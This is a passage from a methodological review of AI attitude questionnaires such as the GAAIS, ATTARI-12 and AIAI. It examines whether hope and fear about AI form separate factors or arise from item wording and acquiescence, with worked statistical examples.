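With a correlation of 0.47, many people can still be like Ruth, who is high on both hope and fear. If we divide adults into a more hopeful and a less hopeful half, and separately into a more fearful and a less fearful half, about a third of the more hopeful half would also be in the more fearful half, assuming both scores follow a bell curve. That share would be zero if hope and fear were perfect opposites and half if they were unrelated, so the 2021 answers were somewhat closer to unrelated than to opposite.

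The correction removes only random error, not the effect of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. People who do this score high on the positive subscale and, after reverse scoring, low on the negative one. This weakens the correlation between the subscales, so the relationship between hope and fear may be stronger than 0.47.

### A check against another questionnaire

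If the two subscales measured the same thing, they would correlate about equally with any other measure. In the 2021 study, Schepman and Rodway also gave the first sample the Technology Readiness Index, which asks about consumer technology in general. Two of its four subscales, optimism and innovativeness, are about being drawn to technology, while discomfort and insecurity are about being put off by it. The table shows the correlations, with all negative items reversed.

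| | Optimism | Innovativeness | Discomfort | Insecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive GAAIS | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Negative GAAIS | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Hope about AI goes mainly with optimism about technology, and fear of AI goes mainly with discomfort and insecurity about technology. The negative subscale's slightly lower reliability cannot explain this difference, because it would make every number in that subscale's row a little smaller, and two of them are larger.

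This is stronger evidence than a good fit index because it uses answers from outside the GAAIS. But optimism about technology and hope about AI are similar in wording as well as meaning. Both subscales consist of favourable statements, so people who tend to agree with such statements would produce some of the same pattern.

### Other languages

The table compares results from three translations with the British results. Its figures are for all 20 original items, before any changes to the model. The one-factor figures for the UK are estimates from the published cross-validation indices.

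| Version | Adults | Data collected | Two factors: CFI | Two factors: RMSEA | One factor: CFI | One factor: RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, first sample | 304 | March and June 2021 | 0.987 | 0.032 | about 0.9 | about 0.09 |
| UK, second sample | 300 | July 2021 | 0.998 | 0.011 | about 0.9 | about 0.07 |
| Italian | 236 | 2023–24 academic year | 0.865 | 0.077 | 0.591 | 0.134 |
| Spanish | 644 | February–December 2024 | 0.851 | 0.082 | 0.630 | 0.138 |
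| Hungarian | 704 | Between 2023 and 2025 | 0.951 | 0.058 | Not reported | Not reported |

Two factors fit the answers much better than one in both Italy and Spain. Cicero et al. (2025) tested the Italian version on students and adults the students recruited, and the chi-square fell from 884 with one factor to 405 with two. In the Spanish study, which recruited people through social networks and participants who passed on the link, it fell from 2,251 to 848.

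But by the usual standards, a two-factor model did not fit the answers well in either country. The contrast with the UK is partly due to how the researchers calculated fit. Schepman and Rodway used diagonally weighted least squares. Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, used the same method on their Hungarian data and got the CFI of 0.951 in the table. When they reanalysed the same answers with a variant of the method, which the Spanish researchers also used, the CFI fell to 0.892 and the RMSEA rose from 0.058 to 0.099.

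The typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicted was almost the same each time (0.070 and 0.069), so the model reproduced the data about equally well. Only the way of scoring its errors had changed. The British figure of 0.987 therefore probably overstates how well the two-factor model fits, and is not enough to conclude that the scale works better in English than in Spanish.

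The Hungarian study also gives weaker confirmation than the British ones. Rózsa and colleagues first used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more than factors from random numbers would, and found two. They then ran the confirmatory analysis on the same 704 people. A model usually fits the data used to choose it, so the second analysis adds little to the first. Most of the participants were students or postgraduates, and 79% were women.

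Cicero et al. improved their model's fit by letting the items in two pairs correlate beyond what their shared factor explains, which raised the CFI to 0.907. One pair was about whether AI can outperform employees and humans in general, and the other was about organisations using AI unethically and AI making many errors. The Spanish researchers did the same for three pairs and also deleted four items, which raised their CFI to 0.926.

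Changes like these are reasonable, but making them after looking at the data can fit the model to quirks of the sample. The Spanish researchers checked their revised model on two random halves of their sample, and it fitted both. However, they had used both halves to choose the changes, so neither half could test the model on new data.

Because of the deletions, studies of the GAAIS in different countries do not always use the same questionnaire. The Spanish version has 16 items. The Chinese version has 15, according to *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*. In *Validation of the Bahasa Malaysia Version*, Azman, Rasudin and colleagues (2025) kept 14 after testing the scale on 116 academics at a Malaysian health sciences campus between September and November 2024.

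The item that AI systems make many errors fits the negative factor poorly in almost every study. Its loading was 0.13 in Hungary, and the Spanish and Malaysian researchers both deleted it. This may be because people can doubt AI's competence without fearing it. Someone who thinks AI is unreliable may worry about mistakes in hospitals but doubt that AI will take control of people. Similarly, the item that AI can perform better than humans had a loading of only 0.24 on the positive factor in Hungary, which is consistent with the idea that people can believe in AI's abilities without being hopeful about it.

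Hope and fear are moderately or weakly correlated in every version. In the Spanish version the two factors correlated at 0.48, almost the same as in the first UK sample. Azman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 among 116 Malaysian academics, a sample small enough that the true figure for that group could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.4.

Rózsa and colleagues did not reverse the negative items, so their correlation between the subscales has the opposite sign, at −0.35. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.81 makes it −0.42, which is equivalent to +0.42 in the other studies. In one passage they call the relation strong and say that people with highly positive attitudes tend to have markedly low negative ones. This overstates the relation, because even their figure of −0.38, which adjusts for sex and age, means that one score accounts for only 14% of the variation in the other.

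None of these estimates is close to 0 or 1. The samples differ in language, age and occupation, so the partial separation of hope and fear is unlikely to be unique to British users of Prolific. But students and academics are still a narrow group.

### The ten-item version

The best evidence on a general population comes from Schepman and Rodway (2026), *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. They chose ten of the full scale's 20 items using three earlier UK samples of about 300 people each, from 2021 and 2022. They based the choice on confirmatory factor analysis, Rasch analysis and their own judgement of what the items mean. Rasch analysis tests whether a person's answer to an item depends only on how strongly they hold the attitude being measured and how easy the item is to agree with.

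In 2024 they gave the short scale to a new, representative sample of 500 UK adults. It again had a positive and a negative subscale, and both predicted how comfortable people were with seven types of AI application. The UK data for the 20-item version were collected before the public could use ChatGPT, when many respondents may have had only a vague idea of AI. The 2024 result shows that the two-factor pattern persisted after ChatGPT's release and isn't limited to samples younger than the general population.

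The ten-item scale is less informative about how separate hope and fear are, because the researchers chose its items partly for their fit to a two-factor model. They chose them from 20 items that had already passed a similar filter in 2020, so items related to both hope and fear could have been removed at either stage.

### Two shorter questionnaires

Many surveys have no room for 20 items, or even ten. Two popular shorter scales are the Attitude towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI), which Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues published in 2021, and the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4).

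The ATAI has two acceptance items, on trusting AI and on AI benefiting humankind, and three fear items, on being afraid of AI, AI destroying humankind and AI causing many job losses. In *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, Juranek and Pochwatko (2026) cite the ATAI's low reliability as a reason to prefer ATTARI-12, a 12-item scale with a single score developed by Stein and colleagues.

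The ATAI is unreliable mainly because it is short. Its fear items had an alpha of 0.66 in the psychotherapy study, which implies an average correlation between them of 0.39. The eight negative GAAIS items had an alpha of 0.82 in 2021, which implies an average correlation of 0.36. These correlations are similar, but the ATAI has fewer fear items, so random errors cancel out less.

The Spanish researchers gave their 644 participants both questionnaires. With all fear items reversed, so that higher scores mean less fear, the positive GAAIS score correlated at 0.66 with ATAI acceptance but at 0.37 with ATAI fear. The negative GAAIS score correlated at 0.80 with ATAI fear but at 0.46 with ATAI acceptance. People's answers therefore split in roughly the same place on two questionnaires by different researchers. If hope and fear were opposite ends of one scale, fear on one questionnaire should predict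 acceptance on the other about as well as it predicts fear.

The AIAS-4 yields one score. Grassini (2023), in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, began with five items about AI's influence on people's lives, careers and humanity overall, one of them negative and reverse scored. The exploratory analysis pointed to two factors, so Grassini removed the negative item, which correlated weakly with the others. The remaining four are all hopeful: AI will improve the respondent's life and work, they will use it in future, and it is good for humanity.

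A scale like the AIAS-4 can't show that attitudes to AI are one-dimensional, because it no longer includes questions about fear. Ruth would score near the top and look like an enthusiast, and someone with her hopes but none of her fears would get the same score. The AIAS-4 is a reasonable short measure of hope, but researchers who use it to measure overall attitudes will miss people whose fears have grown while their hopes have stayed the same.

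Researchers are still developing single-score scales. Novotny, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence*, developed one with six items because they considered existing scales too long, not reliable enough or concerned only with negative attitudes. These reasons are practical and would apply whether or not hope and fear are separate. The number of dimensions in a published scale also depends partly on which items its developers kept, so counting scales of each type is a poor way to settle the question.

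### What the scales leave out

The GAAIS, the ATAI and the AIAS-4 cover Ruth's four expectations poorly.

| Expectation | GAAIS | ATAI | AIAS-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons that suit each child | No item | No item | No item |
| Job loss | Only "People like me will suffer", which does not mention jobs | One item | No item |
| Loss of privacy | One item, on spying | No item | No item |
| Weaker bonds between people | No item | No item | No item |

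The evidence for two factors therefore comes mainly from general statements, such as that AI is exciting or dangerous. Beliefs about particular benefits and harms may not form two factors. In the first British sample from 2021, the loadings imply that "sinister" and "dangerous" correlate at about 0.61 (0.85 × 0.71), while two more specific complaints, that AI spies on people and that it makes many errors, correlate at only about 0.15 (0.48 × 0.31). If fears about jobs, privacy and human bonds are as weakly correlated as these two complaints, a questionnaire about them might not produce a single fear factor.

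## Could the two factors come from how the questions are worded?

The hopeful items on the GAAIS are favourable statements about AI and the fearful ones are unfavourable, so its two factors could reflect either two sets of beliefs or different ways of responding to favourable and unfavourable statements.

Self-esteem questionnaires are the classic example of this problem. They mix favourable statements, such as "I feel that I have a number of good qualities", with unfavourable ones, such as "I feel I do not have much to be proud of". People who agree with one should reject the other. Yet *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* describes research in which the favourable and unfavourable statements formed separate factors. Both kinds of statement are about how highly people rate themselves, so the factors are hard to see as two kinds of self-esteem.

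### How wording can create a second factor

*Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales* lists three causes of wording effects: inattention, acquiescence, and difficulty understanding an item. All three lead some people to give the same answer to contradictory statements.

**Inattention.** *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023) cites a finding that careless respondents can distort a questionnaire's factors even when they make up only 10% of the sample. Suppose hope and fear truly correlate at −0.6, but a tenth of respondents choose the same option for every question, so their hope and fear scores are identical. If their scores are as spread out as everyone else's, the correlation in the whole sample is 0.9 × −0.6 + 0.1 × 1, or −0.44. If a fifth of respondents do this, it is −0.28.

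*Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation of acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. In this explanation, readers first accept a statement in order to understand it, and only then reconsider whether they believe it. Reconsidering takes effort, so people who are tired or uninterested may skip it and agree with whatever they have read.

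Respondents may not see two statements as opposites even if the researchers do, especially when the statements have been translated. Scharowski and Perrig point out that people with no strong view may also reasonably mildly agree with both a statement and its opposite.

Researchers who study trust in AI have the same dispute. A widely used questionnaire about trust in automated systems was designed to measure one dimension, but a later analysis found two factors, trust and distrust. Scharowski and Perrig found the same two factors in preliminary results for AI. They think the distinction makes sense in theory, because someone might trust a chatbot to write an email but not to play chess, but that the data have not settled the matter. Critics object that researchers who claim to study distrust have only reversed measures of trust.

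Statistics alone may not resolve such cases. Items on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire on how easy a product is to use, also split into favourable and unfavourable groups. Lewis and Sauro recommended keeping a single score because they saw no theoretical reason for two kinds of usability. For AI, there are theoretical arguments both for and against treating hopes and fears as separate beliefs.

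### The case for a single scale

The ATTARI-12 offers the best evidence that hope and fear about AI are opposite ends of one scale. Stein and colleagues wrote 24 items, then dropped those that were ambiguous, too specific or too similar to others. Six of the remaining 12 are favourable and six are unfavourable, and each set has two items about thoughts, two about feelings and two about intentions.

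This balance keeps acquiescence from inflating the total score. Someone who marks every answer one point too high gains six points on the favourable items and, after reverse scoring, loses six on the unfavourable ones.

Stein and colleagues recruited 601 Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 111, mostly for failing to describe what the study was about (79 people) or finishing in under two minutes (31). They tested four models on the other 490.

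| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 435 | 54 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| General factor, plus factors for thoughts and feelings | 327 | 46 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| General factor, plus a factor for unfavourable items | 110 | 48 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| General factor, plus all three extra factors | 94 | 40 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

In the last three models, every item loads on the general factor, and some also load on an extra factor that is uncorrelated with it. The extra factor accounts for whatever those items share beyond the general attitude. The paper's text gives an RMSEA of 0.03 for the third model, but its table gives 0.06. The table is probably right, because the chi-square alone implies about 0.05.

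The single-factor model fitted poorly. Adding factors for thoughts and feelings reduced the chi-square by 107, while adding a factor for the unfavourable items reduced it by 325 with fewer extra parameters. People's answers therefore depended much more on whether an item was favourable than on whether it was about a thought, a feeling or an intention.

Stein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the scale is essentially one-dimensional, because the general factor accounted for 79% of the variance that the items share and the wording factor for only 21%. These percentages come from adding up the squared loadings. For the general factor, the sum is 3.67 across the favourable items and 2.14 across the unfavourable ones. For the wording factor, which only the unfavourable items have, it is 1.54. The general factor's share is therefore (3.67 + 2.14) ÷ (3.67 + 2.14 + 1.54), or 79%.

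They also report that the general factor accounts for 83% of the variation in people's total scores. Scores were fairly stable over time, correlating at 0.80 when 150 German students answered the questionnaire twice, about a month apart. These results support using the total as a measure of overall attitude.

### What the wording factor might contain

The unfavourable items on the ATTARI-12, such as "I am afraid of AI", are unfavourable in content as well as in wording. If some people have fears that are not simply the opposite of their hopes, those fears would show up in the factor that Stein and colleagues attribute to wording.

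The 79% is also less decisive than it sounds. Even if hope and fear were unrelated, the general factor would account for 50% of the shared variance, provided the six items on each loaded equally strongly. The favourable items would define the general factor, and the unfavourable items would load only on the wording factor. The 79% should therefore be judged on a range from 50% to 100%.

Among the six unfavourable items, the general factor accounts for 58% of the shared variance (2.14 ÷ 3.68) and the wording factor for 42%. An ordinary two-factor model would give the same split if hope and the absence of fear correlated at 0.76, because hope would then account for 0.76², or 58%, of the variation in fear. The wording model differs only in allowing the split to vary between items, which takes five more estimates. How well the two models fit is therefore a poor guide to whether people have one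 attitude plus a wording effect, or hopes and fears that are strongly but imperfectly related.

Hope and fear are closer to being opposites on the ATTARI-12 than on the GAAIS, however we interpret the wording factor. The ATTARI-12 correlation of 0.76 is still much higher than the 0.49 and 0.57 between the two GAAIS factors in Britain.

The loadings on the wording factor are some evidence that it does reflect wording. A habit of answering unfavourable items in a certain way should affect all six about equally, while real fear should show up most in the item that states it directly, "I am afraid of AI". The six loadings are all between 0.45 and 0.61, and that item has the lowest.

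The correlations implied by the loadings also suggest a wording effect. "I would rather avoid technologies that are based on AI" is nearly the opposite of "I want to use technologies that rely on AI", yet their implied correlation after reverse scoring is only about 0.53 (0.69 × 0.77). The avoidance item has a higher implied correlation, about 0.70, with "AI creates problems rather than solving them", which is on a different subject but is also unfavourable. Even on Cacioppo and Berntson's two-process account, approaching and avoiding should be close to opposites, so wording is the more natural explanation of this gap.

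Wording is less convincing as a full explanation of the GAAIS results. If negative wording alone produced the scale's negative factor, the eight negative items should load on it about equally, but their loadings in the first British sample from 2021 ranged from 0.31 (AI makes many errors) to 0.85 (AI is sinister).

### The same items in other languages

Researchers who translated the ATTARI-12 found a similar split but disagreed about what it means. In *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave a Chinese version to 920 undergraduates in May 2025 and analysed two random halves of the sample separately. In both halves, the favourable items formed one factor and the unfavourable items another. With the unfavourable items reverse-scored, the factors correlated at 0.47 in one half and 0.61 in the other.

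Li and colleagues attribute the split to emotional valence. They suggest that students organise their views of AI around good and bad impressions instead of separating thoughts, feelings and intentions. A model with those three factors failed because some correlations between them were close to or above 1. That is good evidence against a three-way division, but it doesn't show whether the two-way division comes from the students' beliefs or the tone of the items.

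Lee, Kim and Ahn (2025) instead favoured the wording explanation in *Validation of the Korean Version of the Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence Scale*. Their exploratory analysis of 223 Korean adults produced a favourable and an unfavourable factor. In a second sample of 223, Stein and colleagues' wording model fitted better than a two-factor model. This is weak evidence for the wording explanation because the wording model is more flexible.

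The Polish results are less clear. Juranek and Pochwatko analysed answers from 332 adults and found that a single factor fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.84. Adding a wording factor raised the CFI to 0.92, but the RMSEA was still poor at 0.125. They got a good fit only after also adding factors for thoughts, feelings and intentions. That model has 30 loadings for 12 items, and they chose it after trying simpler ones on the same people, so it needs testing on a new sample.

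The split appears in four languages, but repeating the result with the same items cannot show whether it comes from beliefs or from wording. *How does item wording affect participants' responses in Likert scale?* notes that the effects of wording can also be stable across countries.

### The AI Attitudes Inventory

In *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, Krägeloh and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that wording alone does not explain the two factors. They began with a much larger set of 96 statements, which they gave to 604 US adults in January 2024. They adapted 44 from questionnaires about robots and wrote 52 specifically about AI. Of the 96 statements, 42 were positive and 54 were negative.

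They chose items using Rasch analysis, one of the methods that Schepman and Rodway used to shorten the GAAIS. Rasch analysis places people and items on the same line. For yes-or-no items, a person has a 50% chance of agreeing when their attitude is level with the item's position, 73% when it is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. For items with five answer options, the model estimates a position for each step between options. An item misfits if people's answers to it differ from the model's predictions, for example if people with very favourable attitudes agree with it less often than predicted.

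Krägeloh and colleagues first reverse scored the negative items and analysed all 96 items together. They removed the worst-fitting items and reran the analysis until the rest fitted acceptably. The 14 items that remained were all positive, even though most of the original items were negative.

The procedure exaggerates this result. Each time a negative item is removed, the positive items have more influence on the line used to judge the other items, so the remaining negative items fit worse. Krägeloh and colleagues describe this and call it a sign of a method effect. The result shows that the two sets of items do not fit well on one line, but it does not show why, and the procedure could have turned a modest difference between the sets into the complete removal of one.

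They then analysed the positive and negative items separately and kept eight of each. Because they did not choose items based on how those items related to the other set, this avoids one problem with the GAAIS, whose developers dropped items that loaded on both factors.

| | Correlations between items |
|---|---|
| Two positive items | 0.54 to 0.73 |
| Two negative items | 0.45 to 0.68 |
| One positive and one negative item (reversed) | 0.09 to 0.26 |

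The two subscale scores correlated at −0.29 without reverse-scoring. Their alphas were 0.93 and 0.91, so random error explains little of the gap between this correlation and −1. Correcting for that error gives −0.32.

Krägeloh and colleagues conclude that wording effects alone cannot explain why the items do not fit one scale, and that the negative items are not simply the opposite of the positive ones. A comparison with the ATTARI-12 partly supports this. The ATTARI-12 loadings imply correlations of 0.31 to 0.61 between a favourable item and a reversed unfavourable one, and even the lowest of these is above the highest such correlation in the AIAI. A wording effect as large as the one in the ATTARI-12 would therefore be too small to produce the AIAI results.

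Some of their own results weaken the conclusion. When they forced the 96 items into two components (a simpler relative of factors), the items split by direction, but many also loaded substantially on the other component. At that stage, they judged a single component to be the most defensible solution.

Phrasing also affected answers within each subscale. Neither subscale met the researchers' standard for fit until they grouped the items with the same opening. Four of the eight positive items begin "I believe", and six of the eight negative ones begin "I am", followed by a word such as "concerned", "afraid" or "worried". The positive items are therefore mostly about what people think AI can do and the negative ones mostly about what worries them, which may explain part of the gap between the two subscales.

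### How much acquiescence could hide

As with the GAAIS, acquiescence could make hope and fear on the AIAI look less closely related than they are. Suppose true hope and true fear each have a variance of 1 and correlate at −0.6. Suppose also that people differ in how readily they agree with statements, and that this adds the same amount to both of a person's scores, with a variance of 0.2. The covariance between the scores, which measures how far they vary together, rises from −0.6 to −0.4, and the variance of each score rises to 1.2. The observed correlation is then −0.4 ÷ 1.2, or −0.33.

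The table repeats this calculation for other values.

| Variance added by acquiescence | True correlation −0.6 | True correlation −0.8 | True correlation −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 0.2 | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| 0.3 | −0.23 | −0.38 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.33 |

The AIAI's corrected correlation of −0.32 could therefore come from a true correlation of −0.6 and a modest amount of acquiescence. If hope and fear were perfect opposites, acquiescence would need a variance of about 0.5, or a third of all the variation in each score. That is possible but would be a very large bias. If acquiescence is the only bias, the AIAI results are strong evidence that hope and fear are not perfect opposites, but only weak evidence against a fairly close relation between them.

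Krägeloh and colleagues did not measure acquiescence, but they found that people who reported more psychological distress scored slightly higher on both subscales. Acquiescence would produce this pattern, although there are other explanations.

The AIAI's answer options may have weakened the correlation further. They run from "not agree at all" through three degrees of agreement to "completely agree", with no option for disagreeing. Someone who mildly likes AI and someone who loves it might both choose "not agree at all" for every negative item and get the same negative score.

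Hope and fear scores could correlate at only −0.47 even if hope and fear were perfect opposites. This would happen if views followed a bell curve on a single line from hostile to enthusiastic, centred on indifference, with people on the favourable side scoring the minimum for fear and people on the hostile side scoring the minimum for hope. The correlation would fall short of −1 because half of the people would be tied at the bottom of each scale. Acquiescence with a variance of only about 0.12 would weaken it further, to −0.32.

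The AIAI averages rule out the extreme case in which nobody agreed at all with both sets of items. The published group averages work out at about 2.8 out of 5 per item for the positive subscale, and about 3.2 for the negative subscale among White and Black participants, who made up 85% of the sample. In the extreme case, everyone would score 1 on at least one subscale, so the two averages could add up to 6 only if everyone scored 5 on the other. Many people must therefore have agreed with both sets to some extent. They may hold both sets of beliefs, as Ruth does, or they may tend to agree with survey statements in general.

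Inattention is another possible explanation. The AIAI participants answered 96 statements about AI and 21 about their mental state, and Krägeloh and colleagues excluded only five of 609, all for taking more than two hours. Stein and colleagues excluded 18% of their respondents from a survey that took three to five minutes. In the Polish study, 42% of the people from one recruitment platform failed a check that told them which answer to choose. If a fifth of the AIAI participants had ticked the same option throughout, a true correlation of −0.6 would have come out as −0.28.

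### What the items ask people to compare

The ATTARI-12 and the AIAI differ at least as much in content as in method. Chemnitz University of Technology's *ATTARI* lists all the ATTARI-12 items, and the table compares some of them with paraphrased AIAI items.

| Questionnaire | Favourable item | Unfavourable item |
|---|---|---|
| ATTARI-12 | AI will make this world a better place | AI has more disadvantages than advantages |
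| ATTARI-12 | I want to use technologies that rely on AI | I would rather avoid technologies that are based on AI |
| AIAI | AI could improve health care | AI could cost people their privacy |
| AIAI | AI could reduce inequality by widening access to education and health care | AI will lead people to interact less with one another |

It would be odd to agree with both ATTARI-12 items in either pair. To answer "AI has more disadvantages than advantages", people have to weigh the good against the bad, which puts both on a single scale. But Ruth could agree with all four items in the AIAI pairs without contradicting herself, and so could an AI researcher who is enthusiastic about medical uses and worried about surveillance.

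An AI enthusiast could also easily agree with several of the AIAI's negative items. One is about concern that people may use AI for malicious purposes such as cyberattacks. People who like AI can worry about this, just as people who love cars can worry about drunk drivers.

Question wording could explain much of the difference between the questionnaires. The correlation between hope and the absence of fear is about 0.76 on the ATTARI-12, which asks for overall evaluations, and 0.32 on the AIAI, which asks mostly about particular benefits and harms. The British results for the GAAIS, which has items of both types, fall in between. In attitude research terms, the ATTARI-12 measures an attitude and the AIAI is closer to measuring beliefs. A person can have one overall attitude to AI and still hold positive and negative beliefs that are only loosely related.

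The three questionnaires also differed in their samples and answer options, so the difference may not be due to content alone. A better test would give the same people both general and specific items, with the same answer options, and compare the correlations.

### Separating content from wording

To separate beliefs from wording, researchers need items that assert a benefit, deny a benefit, assert a harm, and deny a harm. Here are four invented examples.

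| | Favourable statement | Unfavourable statement |
|---|---|---|
| About a benefit | AI will improve health care | AI will do little for health care |
| About a harm | Most people's jobs are safe from AI | AI will cost many people their jobs |

If the factors reflect content, then after reverse scoring the two health care items should form one factor and the two job items another. If they reflect tone, the two favourable statements should form one factor and the two unfavourable ones another. If hope and fear are opposite ends of one scale and wording doesn't matter, all four items should load on a single factor.

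A design like this also lets researchers estimate acquiescence. Suppose two favourable statements about benefits correlate at 0.5, and a favourable and an unfavourable statement about benefits correlate at −0.3 before any reverse-scoring. If all the items are equally good measures, the shared belief raises the first correlation and lowers the second by the same amount, while acquiescence raises both equally. The belief must then contribute 0.4 and acquiescence 0.1.

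Acquiescence can make hope and fear look less closely related than they are. Suppose that statements predicting a benefit correlate at −0.1 with statements predicting a harm. Dividing −0.1 by 0.5 suggests that hope and fear correlate at −0.2, which looks like strong support for two dimensions. Subtracting 0.1 from both figures to remove acquiescence gives −0.2 ÷ 0.4, or −0.5.

Researchers who study personality already use this design. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* reports that every scale in that questionnaire has equal numbers of items worded in each direction, so acquiescence cancels out of the scores. The researchers still had to add an acquiescence factor to their model of the answers to individual items, and it substantially improved the fit.

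Among AI attitude scales, the ATTARI-12 comes closest to testing whether the two factors come from wording. It has favourable and unfavourable items about thoughts, feelings and intentions, so Stein and colleagues could show that an item's direction matters more than which of the three it covers. But it doesn't have items worded both ways about specific benefits and harms. The GAAIS and the AIAI don't either, so neither can separate fear from unfavourable wording.

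Such items are hard to write. Adding "not" to a statement makes it easy to misread, and a statement that denies a harm may sound like praise. People might agree that "Most people's jobs are safe from AI" because they think AI is too feeble to replace anyone, or because they expect its benefits to create new work. Researchers would need to check how respondents understand each item before relying on the factors.

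Another option is to drop the unfavourable items. The ATTARI-WHE, a later nine-item questionnaire from the ATTARI-12 team about AI in work, health care and education, has only favourable items, so it cannot produce a factor for unfavourable wording. But acquiescence no longer cancels out of the total and, like the AIAS-4, the questionnaire does not measure fear.

Statistical models that include a factor for people's general tendency to agree can estimate how strongly hope and fear are related across a population, but they are less useful for individuals. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* found that these models do not recover a person's score free of wording effects. If someone scores high on both hope and fear, researchers cannot tell from that questionnaire alone whether the person is ambivalent or just inclined to agree.

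## Are two dimensions enough, and how do they combine in one person?

Separate scores for hope and fear distinguish Ruth from Tom, but two scores may be too few. Ruth fears for jobs, privacy and relationships between people, and others may have only one of these fears. Hope may also consist of several beliefs.

### Power as a third factor

Shum and Lau (2024), in *Perils, power and promises*, gave the GAAIS online to 740 smartphone users in Hong Kong aged 45 to 78 in June 2023. Their exploratory factor analysis produced three factors. Perils is the familiar fear factor, promises covers AI's possible benefits, and power covers how capable AI is compared with people.

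This is consistent with the Hungarian and Italian results, in which the GAAIS items about AI's abilities fitted the hope factor awkwardly.

A Turkish questionnaire had the same difficulty with a negative item, "Artificial intelligence will take over the world". In *Development of the Artificial Intelligence Perception and Attitude Scale (AIPAS)*, Dinler (2025) found that the model fitted better when this item also counted towards the positive factor. Dinler suggests that some people pictured a disaster and others pictured AI solving the world's problems. People can be glad or alarmed that AI is powerful, so questions about its power are poor measures of either hope or fear.

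The power factor comes from an exploratory analysis of one sample, so it still needs a confirmatory test on new people.

### Scales with four parts

The number of factors also depends on what researchers ask about. Dinler's scale has four. Two are positive and negative perceptions of AI, and the other two measure how much people use AI to make media and talk to chatbots, so the scale doesn't divide hopes or fears any further. It is based on the answers of 1,600 people he recruited through WhatsApp groups in March and April 2024. Three quarters were women and 65% were aged 18 to 25.

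Positive and negative perceptions correlated at +0.32, which Dinler takes as a sign that one person can hold both. The negative items were probably not reverse-scored, because they averaged only 3.22 out of 7 and included statements such as "Artificial intelligence should be banned". If so, people who were more hopeful about AI also tended to be more fearful of it.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey items whatever they say, probably explains part of the correlation between hopes and fears. People with more negative perceptions also reported more chatbot use (a correlation of 0.26), and it is hard to see why people who want a ban would use chatbots more. But if hopes and fears were in fact unrelated, acquiescence would have to account for about a third of the variation in each score to produce the correlation of 0.32 between them.

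Other questionnaires do divide fear, including two described in *Fogyasztói szegmensek a mesterséges intelligenciával kapcsolatos attitűd alapján* (Molnár and Horváth, 2026), a Hungarian study of consumers. The 21-item AI Anxiety Scale has four parts, covering having to learn about AI, losing jobs to it, AI being misused or getting out of control (labelled "sociotechnical blindness"), and humanlike machines ("AI configuration"). The 12-item Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale instead divides fear by whether an AI system recognises, predicts, recommends or decides. Of Ruth's three fears, only job loss has its own part on either scale.

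### Do fears about jobs, privacy and human bonds move together?

*Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 possible harms of AI, including job loss, surveillance by authoritarian governments, inequality and people's relationships with AIs. All 16 concerns correlated positively with one another, at 0.48 on average, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

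Travis M. presents these as two separate pieces of evidence for a general level of concern, but they are nearly the same result. If all 16 concerns correlated at exactly 0.48, the largest factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variation.

The list doesn't include ordinary privacy breaches or people drifting apart. The AIAI has items on both, and its negative items all correlated at 0.45 or more. But Krägeloh and colleagues chose those items because they fit together, which would have removed any fear that didn't correlate with the rest. Travis M. kept all 16 concerns and still found a similar average correlation, so the Clearer Thinking result is better evidence that fears are correlated.

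The fears are only loosely related, though. At a correlation of 0.48, one fear accounts for 23% of the variation in another, and part of that may come from people's habits in answering 16 questions with the same five options. Some fears also differ in who holds them. More conservative participants were slightly less concerned about inequality and about bias in AI systems, but politics was unrelated to the other 14 concerns.

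A single fear score therefore summarizes fairly well how worried someone is in general, but it is a poor guide to whether they are worried about their job. None of these questionnaires covers fears about solidarity with strangers, so there is no evidence on whether those fears correlate with the others.

### Sorting people instead of questions

Factor analysis groups questions that people answer in similar ways, while latent profile analysis groups people who give similar answers. Latent profile analysis assumes that the population is a mixture of a few hidden groups, each with its own average on every score. It estimates those averages, the size of each group and each person's probability of belonging to each one.

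Suppose half of adults belong to a group whose hope scores average 4 and half to a group whose scores average 2, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. At a score of 3.5, the hopeful group's curve is at 0.82 of its peak height and the other group's curve is at 0.17. The probability that someone who scores 3.5 belongs to the hopeful group is therefore 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.17), or 83%.

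The researcher has to decide how many groups there are, usually by comparing models fitted with one group, two groups and so on. One common measure is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower for models that fit the data better and higher for models that estimate more values, so a lower score is better.

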